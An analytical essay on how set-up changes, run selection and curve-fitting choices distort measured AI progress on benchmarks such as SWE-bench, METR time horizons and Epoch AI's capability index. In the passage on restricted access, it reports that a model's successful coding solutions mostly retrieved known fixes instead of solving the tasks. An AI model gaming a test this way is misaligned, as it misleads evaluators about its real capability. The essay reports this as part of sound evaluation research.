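The measured gain between two releases is the true gain, plus any shift from a change in the test set-up, plus random error. Averaging more runs reduces the random error but not the shift, so if the set-up changed, the analyst becomes more confident in a biased estimate.

Computing resources can cause such a shift. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Increases up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Beyond that, the model could use approaches that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises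 scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers documented and matched the set-ups. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, but did not measure by how much. Running the test on different days would average out that effect, but not the effect of a memory limit, which applies to every run.

Changing the scaffold can have a much larger effect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on one scaffold and 34.9% on another. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained on the second scaffold, solved 31.4% on the first and 34.4% on the second. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 32 points to half a point when the scaffold changed.

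Researchers disagree about how typical this is. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which changing only the scaffold moved a score by more than 9 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most such figures come from single runs. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, 8 of the 12 differences between scaffolds were reliably within 5 points.

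METR (2026) reached a similar result for time horizons. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. With Claude Code, raising the token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR's intervals are wide, though, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

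The evidence from Liu and Han is stronger than the collected cases because it includes the reruns. It suggests that large shifts between well-built scaffolds are exceptions, but these exceptions are hard to predict. With one model, a scaffold called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one of them. Analysts therefore can't correct for a change of scaffold by adding a fixed number of points to every model's score.

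Graders and prompts can also shift scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are faulty, so repairing them between two releases could change the score considerably. Leaving out even a few tasks can change a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set.

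Rerunning a test with a single prompt cannot reveal how much the prompt's wording shifts the result. If testers instead draw several equivalent prompts at random, the effect of wording becomes random error, which they can estimate and average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the variance formula in this way.

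A change of set-up can make a large gain look like a decline. The coding-software company Cursor found that 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It then restricted internet access and hid the projects' history:

| | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.8 Max | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 74.7% | 87.1% | 12.4 |
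| Restricted access | 54.0% | 73.0% | 19.0 |

Suppose Composer 2.5 were the older model and the testers tightened the rules before the next release. They would compare 74.7% with 73.0% and report that progress had stopped, even though the newer model scored at least 12 points higher under either set of rules. If they had relaxed the rules instead, the apparent gain would have been 33 points.

In a longer series, one change of set-up distorts only one gain. If each release improves by 5 points and a new grader takes 4 points off every score from the fourth release on, the measured gains are 5, 5, 1, 5. The low gain is easy to recognise once later gains return to 5. If the low gain is the most recent one, however, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether progress slowed or the test became harder.

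### Re-running an old model

Testers can separate the effect of a new set-up from a real gain in capability by running an older model in the new set-up. The change in the older model's score estimates the effect of the set-up, and the difference between the older and newer models' scores in the new set-up estimates the real gain.

METR did this on a large scale in January 2026, when it moved to a bigger task suite and new testing software and re-estimated 14 models. For two of them, the time horizons in minutes were:

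| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite and software | 138 | 289 |
| New suite and software | 214 | 320 |

When METR re-ran GPT-5 on the new suite, its time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The first release on the new suite reached 320 minutes, a gain of 0.6 doublings over the re-run result. Without the re-run, the gain would have appeared twice as large, at 1.2 doublings. The old suite had shown a gain of 1.1 doublings for the same pair of models. A re-run therefore makes a comparison consistent, but it does not show which suite measures the gain more accurately, and METR's intervals for these horizons are wide enough to cover both results.

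The shift differed from model to model, so re-running one model would not have been enough. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Re-running only GPT-4 would have wrongly suggested that the new suite was harder for every model. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, and estimates that progress looks 20% faster as a result.

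METR also checked the software separately by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon in the new software (164 minutes, compared with 122 in the old), but that difference could easily be noise.

The re-run also needs several runs in each set-up. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, one run in each set-up estimates the shift to within about 4.2 points (95% confidence interval). Five runs in each narrow this to about 1.9 points. The choice of tasks adds no error if the tasks stay the same and the aim is only to correct scores on that benchmark.

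Sometimes the check is impossible because the developer has withdrawn the old model. METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because these models would have needed major changes to the scaffold. An old model may also do badly in a scaffold designed for newer ones, which would exaggerate the gain. Where possible, testers should therefore run both models in both set-ups, as in the two tables above. If the gain is similar in each, the choice of set-up matters little; otherwise, they should report both figures.

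### The best of several runs

If a developer runs a test several times and publishes only the highest score, that score is too high on average. When scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this raises the published score by 1.3 points for three runs and 2.3 points for ten. On a 30-question mathematics test with a standard deviation of 5 points, publishing the best of ten runs raises the score by almost 8 points.

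Reporting the best of several runs biases a score upward, which distorts measured progress when the bias differs between releases. If the older model's score is the best of ten runs and the newer model's is an average, the comparison can hide a true gain of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Scores are also inflated when developers try several versions of a system and report the best one's score on the test they used to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured an inflation of 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows by simulation how a company can raise its position on a public ranking by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best. Scoring the chosen version on fresh questions removes the bias. METR, for example, chooses each model's scaffold using a small set of development tasks and measures the horizon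 on others.

Keeping the best of several attempts is legitimate if that is how people will use the model. In the flight-delay experiment, choosing the best of three attempts on separate data improved the typical result almost as much as upgrading to the larger model. But choosing the highest score also favours runs that break the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring runs.

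Record scores on public leaderboards involve a similar selection, this time among models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top score of 79.2% in its snapshot of SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high, because luck probably helped the leading entry finish first out of 173. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still have been real improvements, since the earlier records were inflated too and much of the inflation cancels in the difference. An unusually lucky record is more of a problem, because slightly better models will fail to beat it and the wait for the next record will look like a plateau.

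## Uncertainty in long-run capability measures

The best models soon score close to 100% on any single benchmark, so one benchmark can't track progress for long. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cover longer periods by combining tasks or benchmarks of very different difficulty. Each is estimated with a statistical model, so its errors come from that model's assumptions as well as from the test results.

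### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four skilled people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate instead.

It then runs the AI model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In METR's formula, the probability that the model succeeds on a task of human length *t* is

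*p* = σ( *β* × (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours, and its 50% and 80% horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon on this curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or about 1 hour 10 minutes.

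METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. To stop large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap, resampling task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refitting the curve each time. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome. If the attempts were independent and the fitted curve were correct, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the real share was 83%.

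METR fits the same kind of curve to every bootstrap resample, so the bootstrap can't show whether that kind of curve has the wrong shape. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated that relationship from the data instead, six models' horizons in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The new curves also predicted results on unseen task families more accurately on all 12 measures they used.

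### How Epoch AI estimates the ECI

METR can give every model the same tasks, but Epoch AI relies partly on other people's test results, and few models have taken the same set of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to put such scattered results on one scale. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

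score = σ( *α* × (*C* − *D*) )

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model whose capability is one unit higher scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

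The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. The published index (ECI) sets these models at 150 and 130, so one unit in the paper is worth about 24 ECI points. Claude 3 Opus's capability of 1.67 in the paper converts to 126.7, close to its later ECI of 126.5.

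Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models tend to score higher than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A model's ECI therefore depends on which benchmarks it has been tested on. If the first published scores for a new Claude model came mostly from coding benchmarks, its first ECI would probably be too high, and the later correction could look like a slowdown in progress.

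Scores near 0% or 100% also measure capability imprecisely. At a score of 95%, an error of one percentage point changes the implied capability five times as much as at 50%. A frontier model often scores near 100% on old benchmarks and near zero on the hardest new ones, so its estimated capability depends mainly on the few benchmarks where its score falls in between. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

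### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

METR's intervals are widest for the best recent models. The table gives the width in doublings, so an interval from 2 to 8 hours has a width of two. The first four rows are METR's estimates from January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.1 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.4 |
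| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 2.7 |

GPT-4's interval is also fairly wide, probably because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. When difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

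The suite has too few long tasks for the newest models. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of those. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts 37% success at 30 hours, so the part of the curve below 37% is extrapolated. The model's horizon depends heavily on a few failures on long tasks, and a resample that omits them produces a very long horizon. That is why the interval is much wider above the estimate than below it, with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate and a lower bound less than half of it.

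Adding tasks to a suite can narrow the uncertainty interval, but only temporarily. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. The larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, lowered the upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR published a result for Opus 4.6 with an interval as wide as before the expansion. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger suite as nearly saturated.

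An interval of 3.6 doublings covers almost 11 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would probably be between 15 and 40 hours. A month later, the interval for Opus 4.6 contained that entire range and extended down almost to Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. Opus 4.6 was clearly better on the tasks both models had attempted, but METR could not tell whether the horizon had barely grown or had already reached the level forecast for December.

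In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and repeated its warning about readings above that length. METR released a new set of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these cover more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

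The old suite contains no task as long as a working week, so the GPT-6 Astra result depends on the new tasks and on METR's estimates of how long people would take to complete them. The result applies mainly to work that a computer can check. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If future suites give more weight to tasks like this, measured horizons could become shorter even if the models were no worse at coding.

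One way to work around the shortage of long tasks is to track the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is a little over an hour, and the suite has many more tasks in that range. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, but the 80% horizon depends even more on the shape of the curve.

### How far the choice of analysis moves the estimates

In early 2026, METR discovered a mistake in its horizon calculation. The code included a regularization penalty on steep slopes, meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, so the published trend was a little too steep. On March 3, METR effectively removed the penalty, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

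Later that month, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would matter. The effects on Opus 4.6 were large:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

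In the second row, the model's horizon is shorter even though it is given extra successes. This happens because even strong models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on such a task, one failure counts against the fit ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted 50%. The fit makes the curve shallower to allow for these failures, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. When METR counted the short tasks as passed, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at 9 hours.

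METR also tried curves that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on unseen task families. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this shared-slope curve predicted better than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures. METR's use of a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

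A few tasks can substantially change a model's 50% horizon. Instructions or solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving these tasks out changes the horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. That drop is almost entirely due to RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

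The same test runs can show progress ahead of the trend or behind it, depending on whether those 34 tasks are included. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon should have grown by about 0.85 doublings in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On all tasks, it grew by 1.3 doublings. On private tasks alone, it grew by between 0.4 and 0.7 doublings, if Opus 4.5's private-only horizon is within the usual 10% of its all-task horizon.

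METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, because overestimates move tasks into that group. This exaggerates the horizons of models near the top of the range.

To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% and barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

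Most of METR's alternatives shorten the newest horizons and leave the older ones nearly unchanged, so they make recent progress look slower. A 36% reduction in Opus 4.6's horizon equals about two months of progress if horizons double every 89 days. METR's human times exclude failed attempts, however, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these raises the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widens the intervals by 14%.

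METR concludes that reasonable analytical choices generally keep the estimates within its published intervals, and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than these choices. For Opus 4.6, combining the choices gives an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the very bottom of the interval. An analyst looking for a slowdown should at least apply the same choices to every model. Switching to a more cautious method only when the newest model's horizon looks suspiciously long would create an artificial slowdown in the data.

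### Errors that change the slope

An error that all models share equally doesn't change the slope of the trend, but an error that affects long tasks differently from short ones does. Bootstrapping each model separately doesn't show this effect, because the resulting intervals contain no information about how the models' errors are related.

The change to Time Horizon 1.1 made the measured trend noticeably steeper. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 came from the old one, some in revised form. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by 5.1 doublings on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one. For frontier models since 2024, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which made measured progress 23% faster. METR had re-estimated fewer models on the new suite, but the two sets of models mostly overlapped. If METR had moved from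 the new suite to the old one, measured progress would have slowed by almost a fifth.

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty, because it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks. For the period since 2023, the new doubling time of 131 days was barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, so a shift this large is somewhat surprising when most of the tasks stayed the same.

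The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on either suite. The two figures agree partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but a long series is also less sensitive to errors at its recent end. Suppose that releases come at equal intervals and each adds half a doubling to the horizon. If the newest estimate is one doubling too low, the slope of a fitted line falls by 5% when the line covers 15 releases and by 40% when it covers only the last five.

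The estimated time horizon of a model like Opus 4.6 could plausibly be off by one doubling, since its uncertainty interval extends to less than half the estimate. A slowdown would show up first in the newest few horizons, which are also the most sensitive to missing tasks and errors in the human completion times.

### Whether a bend could come from the scale

Critics object that neither measure has a natural unit. If one model beats another on tasks of every length, we can reasonably call it more capable. But identifying a slowdown requires comparing the sizes of successive gains, and we have no independent way to check that a gain of 5 ECI points, or one doubling of the horizon, represents the same improvement at every level. A bend in the chart might therefore come from how the scale stretches or compresses capability.

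The ECI gets its spacing from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each counts as one unit. One of the alternatives METR tried for its own data was the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. If an analyst scaled that curve so that the step from 50% to 73% still counted as one unit, the next two steps would count as 1.9 and 4.6. The same scores would show steady progress on one curve and a sharp acceleration on the other. (The difference would be smaller in the full index, because a model near 100% on one benchmark usually has a middling score on another.)

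The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models and with many new benchmarks for mathematics and coding, at which those models are especially good. If the newer benchmarks separate such models more sharply, part of the speed-up could come from the benchmarks. Similarly, new benchmarks in areas that developers have not targeted could make progress appear to slow.

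Time horizons have a more familiar unit, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far. Suppose that for tasks longer than 30 hours, each doubling in length adds twice as much difficulty as before. Models that improved at a constant rate would take twice as long to double their horizons, and the chart would show a slowdown caused entirely by the tasks.

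Ho and colleagues note that their method of measuring capability uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the frontier still rises in roughly a straight line. They also suggest expressing gains in terms of familiar models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units in their paper, so at their trend of 0.55 units a year, the frontier advances by one such step about every two years. This makes the scale easier to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the next step of the same size would be an equal improvement.

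Nguyen and Fithian offer a stronger reply for the METR data. Their analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't need converting into human time. Each additional unit multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task in the suite. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, so the trend METR found doesn't depend much on the exact conversion between difficulty and human time. But the unit has this meaning only for METR's tasks, and the result doesn't show whether the same holds for longer ones.

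METR also reports similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though the time horizons differ greatly in length. An apparent slowdown that began at the same date in several of these series would be harder to attribute to the scale used for any one of them, provided the series did not share tasks.

Comparing leading and trailing developers could also help distinguish a compressed scale from a real slowdown. If the scale is compressed at a certain level, trailing developers' models should also appear to slow when they reach that level, perhaps a year after the leaders did. If progress has slowed for a reason that affects the whole industry, such as a shortage of chips, trailing developers should slow at about the same date as the leaders, but at a lower score. The comparison fails if capability becomes harder to improve at a particular level, because every developer would then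 slow at that level even on a perfect scale.

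## Building the frontier series and judging a new release against its trend

Once every model has a score, an analyst must still choose which models to plot and what date to give each one. These choices can change the slope of the trend, and the most common choice hides disappointing releases altogether.

### Which releases belong in the series

When Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in its April 2026 study, it prepared the data in four ways and found that its main conclusions held in all of them:

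| Series | What goes in | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | Each model that scored higher than every earlier one | Small or cheap models pulling the trend down |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Choosing models by their scores |
| Daily best | The highest score so far, on every day | Ignoring long waits between records |
| Daily interpolated | Points on a straight line from each record to the next, on every day | Frequent releases looking like faster progress |

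Epoch AI and METR normally fit their trends only to models that set a record when they were released. Most releases are small, cheap or behind the leaders, so including them would mix the progress of the best models with changes in what other models companies choose to sell. But this rule also excludes strong releases that fall short of the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 on the ECI and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59. Neither beat Claude Fable 5's 162.48, so Epoch AI leaves both out of its trend line. Adding them would lower its slope from 14.2 to 13.5 points a year.

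It's debatable whether Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 belong in the frontier series. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic rates the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In May, Anthropic (2026) had similarly said that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Releasing a less capable model doesn't necessarily mean that a company has failed to build a better one. A series of named releases includes such models, so the analyst should decide which product lines count before looking at the scores.

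The daily-best series stays flat between record-setting releases while the underlying trend keeps rising, so on average it lags the trend by half the time between records. At 14 points a year, the lag is 3.5 points if records come every six months and 0.6 points if they come every month. If companies switched from the six-month schedule to the monthly one, the series would gain almost 3 extra points during the change even if progress were no faster. Switching back would make progress appear to slow. Interpolating between records removes this effect, but the interpolated series ends at the latest record, so it can't reflect the current wait for the next one.

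Both daily series turn a few models into hundreds of data points. Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models span 635 days, but the 635 daily values contain no more information than the 13 scores. Standard errors that treat each day as independent would therefore be far too small. To test how stable its daily results were, Epoch AI left out blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

An analyst also has to choose whether to track one developer or all of them. Ten of those 13 record-setters came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The industry-wide trend therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's progress, and Anthropic could have made no progress in 2025 without changing it. A single company's series avoids this problem but has fewer points, and the company can appear to speed up just by catching up with its rivals.

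### Dates and missing models

On a line that rises 14 points a year, dating a model one month earlier moves it 1.2 points higher relative to the trend. That is about the typical distance between Epoch AI's record-setters and their line. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, so using the earlier date would move it 1.6 points higher. The analyst should use the same kind of date for every model, which in practice means the release date, because outsiders seldom know when internal use began.

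Some models have no public score. Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, but the model does not appear in the September 2026 ECI table. Other models are never released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, scored 50.3%.

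If developers hold their best models back for longer, a series built from public releases will slow even though development has not. For example, if the delay before release grows from zero to three months over a year, that year's releases contain only nine months of progress, and the measured rate falls by a quarter.

An analyst can sometimes estimate a missing score from another measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read Anthropic's index values off a published chart and used their close relationship with METR's time horizons to predict a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's tasks could show only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Such a prediction is useful for planning, but using it as evidence about the trend in time horizons would be circular, because it assumes that the two measures still move together.

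### Flat stretches and lucky records

A series of records has flat stretches even if progress is perfectly steady. Two such stretches on the ECI did not mark the start of a slowdown. No model beat OpenAI's o1 for 104 days after its release in December 2024. From 7 August to 18 November 2025, the record rose by only 0.3 points, from GPT-5's 150.0 to GPT-5 Pro's 150.3, while Epoch AI's trend line rose by 4 points.

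A lucky score lengthens the wait for the next record. Suppose that developers release one model a month, that each is truly 1 point better than the last, and that random error moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). If one model happens to score 3 points too high, the next has only a 16% chance of beating it. The following two have chances of 31% and 50%. So there is a 29% chance that none of the three beats the record, even though capability keeps rising by 1 point a month.

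The same luck makes the frontier look more advanced than it is. With the numbers above, the record is on average 1.0 point higher than the newest model's true level, or one month of progress. A constant excess wouldn't affect the slope, but the excess depends on how often companies release models. If they released two a month and capability still rose by 1 point a month, the average excess would grow to 1.6 points, because more models would have a chance to set the record by luck. A change in the release schedule can therefore cause a small, temporary speed-up or slowdown in the measured series.

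A model may score well above the trend because its developer made it unusually large, rather than by luck. The record is then genuine, but it may still take a long time for ordinary models to catch up.

### How far from the line the next model can fall

To judge a new release, the analyst fits a straight line to the earlier models and calculates a prediction interval, which extends this far above and below the line:

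± *k* × *s* × √( 1 + 1/*n* + (*t*\* − *t̄*)² / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² )

Here *n* is the number of earlier models, *t* are their release dates, *t̄* is the average of those dates and *t*\* is the new model's date. The residual scatter *s* is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the squared distances, divides by *n* − 2 and takes the square root. The multiplier *k* comes from Student's *t* distribution. For a 95% interval it is close to 1.96 when there are many models and larger when there are few, because a few points give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

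The 1 under the square root represents the new model's own scatter. The term 1/*n* allows for error in the height of the line. The last term allows for error in its slope, which matters more the further the new date is from the middle of the series.

GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, is a good test case because it made the smallest gain of any record-setting reasoning model. A line fitted to the six earlier record-setters, from o1-mini to GPT-5, rises by 14.1 points a year, with a residual scatter of 1.1 points. The line predicts a score of 152.6 for GPT-5 Pro's release date. With six models, *k* is 2.78 and the square root is 1.32, so the 95% interval is 152.6 ± 4.1.

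GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3. It had gained 0.3 points on GPT-5 where the trend implied 2.3, which looks like a stall. Yet its score was well inside the interval. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was above the trend, and the line through all 13 record-setters has almost exactly the slope that the first six gave. (These are the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, so an analyst in October 2025 would have worked with slightly different ones.)

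Two more models would not have helped much. With eight models spread evenly over two years, *k* is 2.45 and the square root is 1.27, so the half-width is 3.1 times the residual scatter. If the scatter is 1.2 points, as it is for Epoch AI's 13 record-setters, the half-width is 3.6 points, or about three months of progress. With this spacing, the trend predicts a gain of 4 points per release. If the previous model was exactly on trend, a new model that gains only 2 points is well within the interval, and one that gains nothing is barely outside it.

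Most "disappointing" releases are therefore weak evidence about the trend. More data would help only partly, because even if we knew the trend line exactly, the 95% prediction interval would still extend 1.96 times the scatter above and below it.

The textbook formula also gives too narrow an interval for these data, because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which models set the records. Epoch AI's method accounts for this by refitting the trend in each of 500 bootstrap samples of the index, adding the scatter around each line, and taking the middle 90% of all the resulting predictions. For 13 August 2026, the trend line is at 164.5. The formula gives a 90% interval of 162.1 to 166.9, and Epoch AI's method gives 161.2 to 169.9, which is almost twice as wide.

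Epoch AI's interval applies to the next model that sets a record, which limits what it can reveal about a slowdown. A new record had to exceed Fable 5's 162.48, and the lower end of the interval did not reach that level until 17 September, 100 days after Fable 5's release. Before then, no new record could have fallen below the interval. In a series that contains only records, a slowdown shows up mainly as a long wait for the next one. To judge whether a particular release was disappointing, the analyst needs a series of named releases and an interval based on their scatter.

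### Anthropic's index and the jump at Mythos Preview

The best-documented departure from a trend is upward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, introduced Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It applies Epoch AI's method to data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public data share few models and benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

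To build its trend, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and drops any model that did not beat the company's previous best. In the Claude Opus 4.7 card, published nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within normal error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

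With eight models, the 95% prediction interval extends about three times the residual scatter above and below the trend. So Opus 4.7 is on trend by any reasonable standard, and Mythos Preview is outside the interval if the scatter is below about 1.9 points.

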